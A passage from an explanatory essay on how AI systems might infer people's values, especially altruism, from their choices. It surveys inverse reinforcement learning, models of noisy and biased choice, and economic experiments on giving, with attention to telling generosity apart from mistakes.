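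People often agree about each other's motives. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

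The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, names their paper and argues the opposite, that behaviour can be enough to attribute a utility function to an agent. (A utility function plays the same part here as a reward function.) *PreDCA*, another writer's summary of her proposal, includes this formula, in which K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function U:

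P(U) ∝ 2^−K(U) / P(a random policy does at least as well by U)

A utility function scores well if it is simple and the agent's choices satisfy it much better than random choices would. Suppose someone faces thirty different offers and each time picks whichever option leaves the two people with more in total. A person choosing at random would do the same about one time in a billion. If the utility function that values this total takes 20 bits to describe, its score is 2^30 divided by 2^20, or about 1,000. This is higher than the score of the opposite utility function, which is about one in a million because every policy does at least as well by it, and higher than the score of a utility function of zero, which is at most 1.

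This approach still needs an assumption about what a random policy is. One commenter on the summary considered the case where every sequence of actions is equally likely. Over a long enough life, the approach would then select another degenerate reward function, one that gives a reward of 1 for acting exactly as this person does and 0 for anything else. The suggested fix is to make simple policies more likely than complex ones.

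The formula also makes the normative assumption that people want what they are unusually good at bringing about. I think most people would accept that as a rule of thumb, but it is least reliable in the cases that matter here. Someone who wants money but has mixed up the two boxes on the form will give all thirty times, and under the formula this would count as wanting to give.

Kosoy also conjectured that a sufficiently capable agent's utility function is essentially unique. When a reader questioned this, she agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested repairs. One can change the utility of what follows an action the agent never takes without changing the agent's behaviour. If someone always gives their money away, their behaviour doesn't show how much they would have valued what else they could have done with it.

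Other researchers fix the planner in advance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a method by Orseau and colleagues for judging whether something is an agent with goals or "just a device". The method favours simple utility functions and assumes that an agent takes the best action except for occasional random slips. This assumption rules out the backwards planner, but it also rules out anyone who consistently makes the same mistake.

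A different reply relies on how a person's values fit together. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people value many things because those things lead to others they value, so a system can infer some values from others. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, she probably values being vaccinated, and probably because she doesn't want flu. Similar reasoning can expose a mistake. If Ben takes a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the tin. If we know he hates anchovies, we should think a misreading more likely.

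This is probably the most useful of the replies for interpreting a sacrifice. A gift fits with the rest of someone's life if they spend every weekend raising money for strangers, but the same gift looks more like a misunderstanding if it comes from someone who told a friend that morning that they needed every penny for the rent. But to draw this inference, we have to start from some values and assume that people pursue their ends in roughly sensible ways. Miriam's values would be equally coherent if she wanted flu and was consistently wrong about how to get what she wanted. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an assistant should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes because they think it is harmless.

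Hardly anyone thinks people get everything backwards, so a designer risks little by assuming they don't. A gift of money that may come from a misread form is harder to interpret, because people do misread forms. A designer who assumes they never do will count every such gift as generosity, while one who assumes that anyone giving up money must have misread something will count every gift as a mistake.

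## Let the model value other people's welfare

A designer can avoid treating every gift as a mistake by giving other people's welfare a place in the reward function.

### One number for altruism

Villin and Dimitrakakis do this with one extra number per person. Each person i has an intrinsic reward, r_i, which scores how things go for them alone, and an altruism weight, λ_i, which sets how much other people's intrinsic rewards count. In a group of n people, person i pursues this total:

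R_i = r_i + λ_i / (n − 1) × (the sum of everyone else's intrinsic rewards)

Dividing by n − 1 turns the sum into an average, so nobody becomes more altruistic just by joining a larger group. With two people, the formula is simply

R_1 = r_1 + λ_1 r_2

Someone with a weight of 0 ignores the other person's welfare, someone with a weight of 1 cares about it as much as their own, and someone with a negative weight would give up some of their own welfare to make the other person worse off. The scale goes back to a 1966 proposal by Jack Sawyer.

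Suppose a person can keep 10 units of money or give them up so that a stranger gets 30, and each unit is worth one unit of reward to whoever gets it. If λ is the weight the person puts on the stranger's reward, keeping scores 10 and giving scores 30λ, so the two are equal when λ is one third. Giving is the right choice by the person's own values if λ is higher than that, and an error if it is lower.

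The break-even weight is always the giver's cost divided by the other person's gain. If the stranger would get only 5, it rises to 2. Someone who gives in the first case and keeps the money in the second therefore has a weight between one third and 2, assuming they made no slips. (If they might have slipped, an observer can easily confuse λ with β, the rationality parameter.)

The calculation also depends on what the money is worth to each person. If the giver is well off and the 10 units are worth only 5 to them, the break-even weight falls to one sixth, so a rich person who cares a little about strangers can make the same gift as a poor person who cares a lot.

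### Watching people with different partners

Suppose Anna often helps Ben, and her behaviour implies that helping him is worth 15 to her. She might give his welfare a weight of one half, with the help worth 30 to him, or a weight of one quarter, with the help worth 60. Watching Anna help Ben can't show which is true, because his rewards are part of hers.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that even when an observer knows how altruistic everyone is, watching a single group doesn't resolve the ambiguity of reward shaping, in which different rewards lead to the same behavior. Someone who values a stranger's gain looks the same as someone who wants a thank-you letter.

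Their solution is to watch the same people with different partners. Anna's actions have different consequences when she works with Cara, because Cara responds differently from Ben. If an explanation fits Anna's behaviour with Ben but not with Cara, the observer can discard it. Three people are enough for a two-person task, because each person can be paired with both of the others.

The theorem is that the observer can then recover every altruism weight exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to an added constant. It requires that people's actions have sufficiently different consequences in their two groups. The proof supposes that the observer has Anna's weight wrong and looks for some other mistake that would hide this:

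- The observer could change what Anna expects from the future. But the only change that fits both groups is to add the same amount in every situation, and the effect of a wrong weight varies with how well the others are doing.
- The observer could change Anna's own tastes. But a correction that works when she is with Ben fails when she is with Cara.
- The observer could change the others' tastes. Halving Anna's weight would mean doubling how much everything matters to Ben, and he would then pursue his own ends more reliably than he actually does.

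All of this is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, because the theorem takes the planner as given. Reversing everyone's tastes and planners would leave their behaviour and altruism weights unchanged. Anna would still care about Ben, but Ben would hate money, and each of her gifts would be a failed attempt to spare him from it.

These assumptions make the result possible:

- Everyone usually chooses what serves their total reward, given how the others behave. In the proof, everyone is equally reliable and the observer knows how reliable that is.
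- Everyone knows what the others want.
- Each person has the same altruism weight towards everybody.
- A person's intrinsic reward depends only on the situation and their own action. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this harmless, because a designer can include any joint effects in the description of the situation.

Assuming that close colleagues know each other's preferences is reasonable, but assuming it of a kidney donor and a stranger is much less so. The assumption also rules out the possibility that a giver is wrong about what the gift will do for the recipient, which is one of the mistakes we most want to detect.

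The equal-weight assumption looks doubtful for someone like Tim Fitzpatrick, who has a chronically ill child and responded to the story of one sick boy. If Anna cared about Ben and Cara to different degrees, watching her with Cara would add evidence but also another unknown.

### Simulated agents and spiteful chefs

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods on simulated agents whose true preferences they knew. In one set of randomly generated games, three agents from a pool of four played at a time, so there were four possible groups. Each agent had a random altruism weight between −5 and 5. The researchers supplied 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or spread over the four. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as random guessing, their best method's error in estimating altruism was 0.352 with one group and 0.024 with four.

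Another of their methods did nearly as well with one group (0.059) as with four (0.040). It assumes that agents behave exactly as the theory describes, which was true here because the researchers used the theory to generate the behaviour. The method was less dependable in games with four players.

The other test was a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which chefs make soup together. Two of three chefs worked each shift. One of the three wanted to cook, another wanted to deliver, and the third wanted to do both. All had altruism weights between −0.25 and 0, so their attitudes toward each other ranged from slightly spiteful to indifferent.

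After inferring what the chefs wanted, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner and chose its altruism weight, from −8 to 8. The best method produced a partner that was almost as useful to the remaining chef as one built from the true rewards. The method's error on this measure was 0.025 after learning from all three pairs and 0.330 after learning from one.

With a rival method that had learned from one pair, making the AI more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse. If an assistant is wrong about what Ben wants, trying harder to help him can harm him more.

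The experiments show that the methods can recover altruism when people behave as the theory assumes. The experiments are much weaker evidence about humans, and Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their measures of suboptimal behaviour capture human irrationality. They also found that inference became difficult when agents were nearly random or nearly flawless. With almost no prior assumption about which rewards were likely, their estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses. Estimates of altruism were more sensitive to the chosen settings than estimates of intrinsic rewards were.

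### Three hundred people and some onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used a similar game with real people. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 identifying as White and 110 as Latino. Two chefs worked in separate halves of a kitchen, each with their own score, and had 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as they could. The participant's onions were near the stove, while the other chef had to walk much further. Participants could pass an onion across a "bridge", but this left less time for their own soups.

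In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but smaller than the variation within each group. The researchers mention gender as another possible influence on sharing, and about 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants.

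The researchers then applied IRL to 2,958 short recordings from that round. Each recording began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Of these, 476 ended on the bridge. In the reward function learned from Latino participants, the other chef's having an onion was worth 0.27 times as much as having onions in one's own pot, compared with 0.08 times as much in the one learned from White participants.

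To test whether these values would carry over to a new situation, the researchers gave them to software agents in a donation task. At each of 100 steps, an agent could keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers manually replaced "onions in pot" with "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource". The agent with the value of 0.27 donated more often than the agent with 0.08.

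The donation agent gets its full reward for having money as long as it has any at all, so giving away one unit from a comfortable balance doesn't reduce its immediate reward. The task therefore involves much less sacrifice than it seems to, which makes 0.27 hard to read as an altruism weight. No people played the task, though Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing whether Latino and White participants would differ in the way the agents did.

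Participants in the original game received a flat $2 for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered, so they gave up only time and points by sharing. Oliveira and colleagues say this may have increased the difference between the groups, and that paying people per soup might change the result.

They also measured only behaviour, not what participants believed or intended. Participants didn't know that the other chef was a bot. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. Some participants may have wanted to help a struggling player, while others may have thought that answering the calls was part of the game or that sharing would earn them points.

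The method treats every act of sharing as evidence that people value sharing, and never tests whether it was a mistake. It adjusts the reward function until a software player behaves like the participants. If someone shares an onion because they misunderstood the scoring, the estimated value of helping rises just as much as if they had shared it out of kindness.

Including more values doesn't solve this problem. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) infers how much weight agents give to several values at once, and tests the approach on simulated firefighting and route choice. But it assumes that the behaviour it learns from is optimal, so it can't treat any of that behaviour as a mistake.

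### Giving at different prices

Economists can test for one kind of error without assuming a particular reward function. They change the price of giving and check whether a person's choices fit any single ranking of the outcomes.

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, had 176 economics students divide tokens with an anonymous student. Each student made eight or eleven decisions. A token was worth one to four points, depending on the decision and on who received it, so giving the other person one point meant giving up anywhere from a quarter of a point to four points. Each point was worth ten cents, and the researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision.

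GARP is the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, if you choose A when you could have had B, you shouldn't choose B on another occasion when you could have had A with something left over. The full axiom also covers longer chains of choices.

Suppose a student has 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to her and 1 to the other person. She keeps 5 and passes 35, so she gets 15 points and the other person gets 35. The values are then swapped, and she keeps 35 and passes 5, so she gets 35 points and the other person gets 15. Each time, she could have produced the outcome she chose the other time with about 13 tokens left over. No stable ranking of outcomes in which more points are better can explain both choices.

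Only 18 of the 176 students violated the axiom, and only three did so severely. When Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people choosing at random, about 78% violated it over eight decisions and about 95% over eleven. Forty of the students always kept everything, which can never violate the axiom, but only 13% of the other 136 violated it. Andreoni and Miller concluded that altruism is rational, in the economist's sense that a consistent set of preferences can explain it.

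The students were also generous in very different ways. Eleven gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them, which fits an altruism weight of 1. Another 25 always made the two payoffs equal. A fixed altruism weight can't explain that if every point is worth the same, because the best choice is then to keep everything or give everything whenever one option scores higher. A system limited to that formula would have to treat deliberate equal splits as errors, even though these students' choices were perfectly consistent.

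The weight may also depend on who is getting more. In a further task, 34 students faced fixed divisions of tokens and chose how much each token would be worth. Eight gave up some of their own money to reduce the other person's, mostly when the other person was getting more.

Later studies found similar consistency. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, had 76 students at Berkeley make 50 decisions each, and most came close to satisfying the axiom. Xue and Ohtsubo (2020), in *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game*, repeated the eleven decisions with students in Japan. In their first study, 85% of the 78 participants had no violations, as did 81% of the 58 in their second, where the stakes were five times as high.

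This is strong evidence against random error. Someone choosing at random would pass the eleven-decision test only about 5% of the time. If someone with stable preferences always passes, passing multiplies the odds of stable preferences over random choice by about 19.

But passing the test doesn't distinguish generosity from an error that a person makes every time. A selfish student who confuses "hold" with "pass" in every decision will pass the test, and so will someone who wants the other person to have everything. One participant in Xue and Ohtsubo's first study gave away every token in all eleven games. The researchers called this anomalous and excluded it from some of their figures, but we can't tell from the choices alone whether the person was exceptionally generous or had misread the form.

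A less extreme misunderstanding would also pass. Someone who doesn't notice that the tokens have different values, and always gives away half of them, behaves exactly like someone who wants to maximise the product of the two payoffs. The averages in Andreoni and Miller's experiment are somewhat reassuring. Out of 40 tokens, students gave away an average of 14.8 when giving was cheapest and 3.4 when it was most expensive, so many of them must have noticed the prices.

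Xue and Ohtsubo acknowledge that participants could produce the same pattern by misapplying a rule that works in everyday life, or by dividing things equally.

Consistency is still useful evidence about how well people choose. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested people's choices for consistency in a large experiment and found that those whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. They reason that if someone's decisions are good, some utility function must fit them. But a utility function can also fit a consistent mistake, so finding one that fits doesn't show that the decisions are good.

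## Choose a model of error and see what it absorbs

Consistency checks detect erratic choices, but they miss mistakes that a person makes every time. To allow for both, a designer has to include a model of error in the planner, specifying what kinds of mistakes people make and how often. If the model leaves out a mistake that people make, the system will usually attribute that mistake to a value they don't have.

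The most popular model in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. People mostly pick the option with more reward, and they slip more often when the options are close. For someone who can keep c units of money or give them up so that a stranger gets b, the chance of a gift is

P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(λb − c)))

Here λ is the altruism weight, so λb − c is how much better giving is than keeping by the person's own values. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly that difference affects the choice. At β = 0 the person gives half the time, however large the difference, and at a very high β they almost always do what they value more.

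### Nine gifts in ten

Suppose someone chooses ten times between keeping 10 units and giving a stranger 30, and gives nine times.

The first model fixes λ at 0, so only the person's own money counts. Since giving is then always the worse option, the best fit is β = 0, which describes someone choosing by coin toss.

If we also fit λ, the model can match the 90% exactly, and the ten choices become about 40 times as likely as under coin-tossing (0.9⁹ × 0.1 against 0.5¹⁰). If those were the only two explanations, this would be strong evidence that the person cares about the stranger.

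We can infer much less from it about how strongly they care. The model predicts 90% whenever β(30λ − 10) is about 2.2. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.44 fits, which describes a fairly careful person who gives the stranger half the weight they give themselves. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.11 fits equally well, but describes a careless person who gives the stranger equal weight. More offers of the same kind will never show which description is right.

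A different offer can distinguish the two descriptions. If the stranger would get only 15, giving is a mistake for the first person, because half of 15 is less than 10, and the model predicts that they give 25% of the time. Giving is still right for the second person, and the model predicts that they give 63% of the time. If the person gives three out of ten times under this offer, the first description is about nine times as likely as the second.

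| Explanation | Stranger gets 30 | Stranger gets 15 | Stranger gets 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.44 | 90% | 25% | 4% |
| λ = 1, β = 0.11 | 90% | 63% | 37% |
| Gives whenever asked, with one slip in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wants only money, but has mixed up the boxes | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Neither of the last two people responds to the stranger's gain. (For the one who mixed up the boxes, a β of 0.22 is enough to produce nine gifts in ten.) Changing what the stranger gets therefore won't tell these two apart. That requires evidence about what the person understood and what principle they hold.

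One might hope that a noisy-choice model would at least fit such people badly. Suppose the person gives nine times in ten when the stranger gets 30 and again when the stranger gets 15. The best fit then pushes λ up without limit and β down towards 0, until only the stranger's gain affects the choice. It predicts 95% and 81%. The twenty choices are only about 1.6 times likelier under a flat 90%, so a designer checking the fit would see almost nothing wrong. Yet the model has concluded that the person cares about nothing but the stranger, when they may have wanted the money and misread the form. (A negative β with λ at 0 would fit perfectly, as one of the sign-flipped pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann described.)

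A third offer, in which the stranger would get only 5, helps distinguish the two explanations. The model that fitted so well predicts gifts 62% of the time, while the person with the mixed-up boxes should still give 90% of the time. It is therefore worth collecting choices over a wide range of offers before trusting any estimate of altruism.

### Guessing β in advance

Designers often set β themselves and fit only the reward function. With a single kind of offer, their choice of β largely determines how generous the person looks. If the person gives nine times in ten at the original price, a β of 1 implies a λ of 0.41, and a β of 0.05 implies a λ of 1.8.

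*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of wrong guesses about β, which measures how reliably people choose, in small grid mazes with simulated people who ranged from random to optimal. A slight underestimate of β did less harm than an overestimate, especially with little data. Guessing slightly low is reasonable in general, but when the behaviour is a gift, it makes people look more altruistic than they are, and an assistant acting on that estimate would give away too much of their money.

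When offers vary, a designer who has to guess β can do better by leaving the weights on the person's own money and the stranger's money both free, instead of fixing the first at 1. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that assuming the wrong β amounts to rescaling the reward function. For example, assuming a β twice the true value halves both weights, so their ratio, λ, stays the same.

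### Low β as a sign that a value is missing

In the first model above, β fell to 0 because the reward function left out the stranger. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a low β as a warning of misspecification, which means that the true explanation lies outside the set of explanations available to the model. The paper reinterprets β as the robot's confidence that its own list of values can explain what the person is doing, rather than as a fact about the person.

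Their robot arm carries a cup to a table. Its list contains three things a person might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. The robot evaluates many combinations of weights on these three things, together with different values of β. It holds the overall size of the weights fixed because doubling the weights and halving β would otherwise change nothing. If every combination of weights fits best at a very low β, the robot flags a possible problem.

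Twelve people guided the robot arm by hand. When the researchers asked them to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right value. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the robot's list, the robot spread its belief evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β. In a later study, 12 participants corrected the arm by pushing it. A robot that estimated β learned fewer wrong lessons from corrections it couldn't explain than one that assumed a fixed β, and it did no worse with corrections it could explain.

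Bobu and colleagues suggest that after raising the flag, a robot could stop and ask, or in some settings dismiss the input and carry on. Dismissing the input makes sense for an accidental shove. But a system that started out assuming self-interest and dismissed every act it couldn't explain would keep that assumption however often the person gave to others.

The warning can also fail to appear. When the starting position was different, some people who were protecting their bodies also happened to move the cup away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. Similarly, a system that saw people give only in public, and whose list included the stranger's gain but not the giver's reputation, would be confident but might be wrong about every one of them.

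In another test, the flag was nearly a false alarm. People asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula gave the best score to lowering it straight down and then moving it across. Their natural movement therefore looked clumsy, though the twelve demonstrations together did reveal what they wanted.

Bobu and colleagues admit that their approach can't distinguish a missing value from a wrong model of how people choose. This is a technical limitation in their kitchen, but with a costly gift it means we can't tell whether the designer forgot to include a reason the person had or a mistake the person made. They also warn that a more flexible list of values is more likely to contain one that fits by accident. Unlimited altruism nearly fitted the person with the mixed-up boxes in this way.

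### Asking for the missing value

A follow-up, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, gives the robot something useful to do when β is low:

1. The person corrects the robot, and the robot estimates β for that correction.
2. If β is below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it what is missing.
3. The person moves the arm from places where the missing consideration is strong, such as right above the laptop, to places where it no longer matters.
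4. The robot learns a new feature from these movements and adds it to its list with a weight of zero.
5. It then goes back to the original correction and uses it to set the weight.

The robot ended up with reward functions that generalised better, from much less human input, than a method that asked for whole demonstrations.

The same procedure could work for gifts. An assistant that couldn't explain a gift might ask the giver to rank some possible recipients by need, from a stranger about to lose their home to one who would buy a slightly better phone. The assistant would learn what the giver means by need, and could then check whether need explains the gift.

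The method assumes that people know what they were trying to correct. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from their laptop surely does. But someone who misread a form has no missing value to teach, and may well make one up if an assistant asks for it.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, deal with a different gap. The value is on the list, but the person wasn't paying attention to it. Their model replaces the single β with one for each value. Applied to the gift, the formula becomes

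P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁λb − β₂c)))

where β₁ is how reliably the person attends to the stranger's gain and β₂ how reliably they attend to their own loss. If β₂ is 0, the person gives without considering the cost. Their choices look exactly like those of someone who considered the cost and didn't mind it. One of these people is making a serious sacrifice, and the other may be about to discover that they can't pay the rent.

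The robot responds by naming the consideration it is unsure about and asking the person to demonstrate the task again with that in mind. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations that followed such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where the worst and best possible results differ by 1. Demonstrations without guidance made it slightly worse (−0.018), as did demonstrations given after people watched the robot's current behaviour (−0.016).

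These changes are small. The researchers had also told everyone beforehand that all four aims of the task mattered, and the explanation always named the right one. So this is evidence that a reminder helps people show a value they already hold, but we can't tell from it how well the question would separate people who forgot the loss to themselves from people who accepted it.

When the robot's list included irrelevant objects such as a fork and an apple, Merker and colleagues had a language model remove the features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary. This filter is sensible for irrelevant objects but riskier for self-sacrifice, because what a typical person would consider necessary is a bad guide to why someone gives a kidney to a stranger.

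### Giving mistakes a structure

Attention is one of several things that go wrong in predictable ways. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that jointly infers what people value, what they falsely believe and how impatient they are.

They model impatience with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the discounting. Under this model, people can reverse their choices as an event gets closer. Someone might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

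In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. She is naive, meaning she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In one set of three trips, a person eats donuts twice and goes to the café once. A model that allows for time inconsistency still assigns a probability of 0.59 to their preferring the café, because temptation could explain both donut trips. A model without time inconsistency infers that they prefer donuts and treats the café visit as noise.

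Giving can resemble the donut shop example. Suppose that helping a stranger is worth 5 to someone immediately, and that they won't feel the loss of the 10 units they give up until rent is due in three days. With k = 1, the loss is discounted to 10/4, or 2.5, so they give. Asked a month earlier, they would have compared 5/31 with 10/34 and refused. A plain noisy-choice model fitted to repeated gifts like this would assign helping a value above 10. A model with discounting can get closer to 5, particularly if the data also include the person crossing the road to avoid charity collectors.

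But the model counts the gift as an error only because Evans and colleagues make the normative assumption that the undiscounted values are the person's real preferences. Few people would object to that assumption for donuts, but one could argue that the person giving the gift saw the stranger's need clearly when face to face with it, and had refused a month earlier because they didn't have to look.

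False beliefs fit into the same framework. Beth's detour also takes her towards a closed noodle shop, and she may have wanted noodles without knowing it was closed. In the model, the probability that she likes noodles rises with the probability that she thought the shop was open. The same reasoning applies to the engineer, who may have thought her report was anonymous.

Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations of Alice's and Beth's lunches. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it, in line with the model. The model's explanations of lunch therefore roughly match people's, but the ratings can't show that either are right, since nobody knows what an invented character really wants.

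Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to attention in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice, then tried to explain the driving with standard IRL. They gave the method the true penalties for hitting cones and parked cars, and let it adjust β, the rate of random moves, the discounting and a bonus for driving on ice. The best-fitting driver was still much noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It mostly drove over the first of the two patches of ice, while the original drove over both about equally often.

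This is encouraging because a mistake can leave traces that no invented preference for ice will reproduce. But Banerjee and colleagues chose the scenario to show this can happen, and a drive involves many linked decisions. A single decision about whether to give has far less structure, so a false preference for giving will be much harder to rule out.

When given the true reward function, their own method recovered the simulated drivers' attention biases fairly well. It did worst on the bias to ignore parked cars, the most dangerous thing on the road, because the model assumes that people tend to notice what matters most, and that tendency outweighs the bias. Similarly, such a model might detect that someone overlooks small losses but miss that they overlook a ruinous one.

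All of these models treat the person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead infers preferences from someone who is still learning. This approach would suit laboratory games, where a player may misunderstand the rules in the first round but understand them by the fifth. The early gifts would then count for less than the later ones as evidence of the player's preferences.

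### How wrong the model can afford to be

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how a wrong model of error affects reward inference. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, and had a robot infer their rewards. They used simulations because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function, so researchers who guessed wrong about someone's biases would never find out.

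Treating a biased person as merely noisy was often disastrous. In some cases the robot would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. One simulated person was too short-sighted to see a large, distant reward and went for a small one nearby. The robot assumed the person had seen both, and inferred that the small one must be nearly as good. An assistant would make the same mistake about a giver who noticed the stranger's need but didn't think about next month's rent.

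When the robot knew the person's bias, it could learn more about their rewards from seven of the eight irrationalities, at some strength, than from perfect rationality. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the robot gained only 0.004 units of information, where about 1.39 would have meant certainty. A driver who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they liked speed, and the robot gained 0.696.

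The gift example shows why this happens. A perfectly rational person gives whenever λ is above one third, so we can't tell from their gifts whether it is 0.5 or 2. Someone with a β of 0.11 gives 63% of the time if λ is 0.5, 90% if it is 1, and almost always if it is 2, so we can estimate how much they care from how often they don't give. But this works only if we already know β, and for real givers we usually don't.

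A rough model of bias may be good enough. Chan and colleagues found that a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that treated errors as noise. Even a model that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better. This suggests that including misunderstanding, inattention and impulse as possibilities matters more than measuring any of them precisely.

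Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove exactly how much error the standard models tolerate, assuming unlimited data. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates none. With a model that assumes noisy choice, the system will correctly identify the best actions if people take the best action more often than any other in every situation, even if their mistakes don't follow the model's formula.

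That covers random slips, but not the mistakes that make self-sacrifice hard to interpret. Someone who has mixed up the boxes, or who gives on impulse whenever a stranger asks, usually takes the action that is worse by their own values, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

Getting the whole ranking right is harder, because the noisy-choice model must then be correct about everything except β. Suppose a person would most like to give everything, then to give half, and least like to keep everything. They choose their favorite option 90% of the time and each of the other two by mistake 5% of the time. The model will infer that they value giving half and keeping everything equally. If they then can't afford to give everything, an assistant using the model won't predict that they would rather give half than keep everything.

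The model also has to be right about consequences and discounting. Skalse and Abate show that if it gets either wrong, even the guarantee about the best action generally fails. Suppose a giver believes that the stranger will get 30, but the true figure is 5 and the system assumes that the giver knows this. Regular giving then seems to require a λ of at least 2, when one third would have been enough to explain it. But the theorem requires exact agreement, and Skalse and Abate expect small errors to do only modest damage.

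No model of error will be entirely right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. They also mention work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a system's mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic. For example, if a donation form allowed only all or nothing, but the system believes the giver could have given half, it will take the full gift as a sign that the giver preferred giving everything to giving half.

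So a designer does better to keep several models of error than to trust one. Models that agree about every gift so far may disagree about the next offer, as those in the table of predictions do once the stranger's gain falls to 15. Observing the person's response to that offer would help distinguish the models.

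## Check whether the person understood the choice

A model of error can include misunderstanding as a possible explanation of a gift, but someone still has to find out whether a particular giver misunderstood. One test is to change the offer so that people who understand it would act differently from people who don't. Economists have run such tests with one game for about thirty years and still disagree about how many of its players are confused.

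### Why mistakes look generous

In a public-goods game, several people each decide how much of their own money to pay into a shared pot. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, used a typical version. Four players start each round with 20 units. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whoever paid in, so each unit paid in brings 0.4 units to every player. Some possible results are:

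- If nobody pays in, everyone ends up with 20.
- If everyone pays in everything, everyone ends up with 32.
- If three players pay in everything and the fourth pays nothing, the three end up with 24 and the fourth with 44.

A player loses 0.6 of each unit they contribute, whatever the others do, so a player who wants only money should contribute nothing. The other three players gain a total of 1.2 from each unit, so contributing is the right choice for anyone who values a unit for another player more than half a unit for themselves.

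Andreoni (1995) pointed out in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* that confusion can look like kindness. A selfish player does best by paying nothing, so a confused selfish player can only err by paying too much. Someone who picks an amount at random pays in half their money on average, which is roughly what players usually pay in the first round. In games where the selfish choice lies in the middle of the range, some players err upwards and others downwards, so much of the error cancels out.

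The person who can keep 10 units or give a stranger 30 is in the same position. If they are selfish, the only mistake they can make is to give. (If they are generous, the only mistake they can make is to look selfish.)

### Paying players by rank

Andreoni removed the usual reason for kindness without changing the best selfish choice. He had 120 economics students play ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round. Forty played the ordinary game. Another 40 were paid by rank, with 95 cents for the player who earned the most points in a round, 87 cents for the next, and so on down to 65 cents. Paying nothing was still the way to win, but the prizes always totaled $4, so players couldn't make the group richer by cooperating. Andreoni counted whatever these players still paid in as confusion. The last 40 saw their rank but received ordinary payoffs, to check whether seeing a ranking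 was enough to make people competitive.

Students contributed 44% of their tokens in the ordinary game, 23% when they saw their rank, and 13% when rank determined their pay. Andreoni concluded that kindness explained between 43% and 67% of cooperation and confusion explained the rest. The range is wide because either kindness or confusion could account for the drop from 44% to 23%. Confusion explained 81% of cooperation in the first round and 14% in the tenth.

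One student who was playing for rank contributed nothing for the first half of the game, then switched to contributing everything. He said he wanted to "give others a chance". He understood the rules, but Andreoni's method counts him as confused, as Andreoni notes. Players may still have reasons for kindness other than the one the experimenter removed.

### Playing with computers

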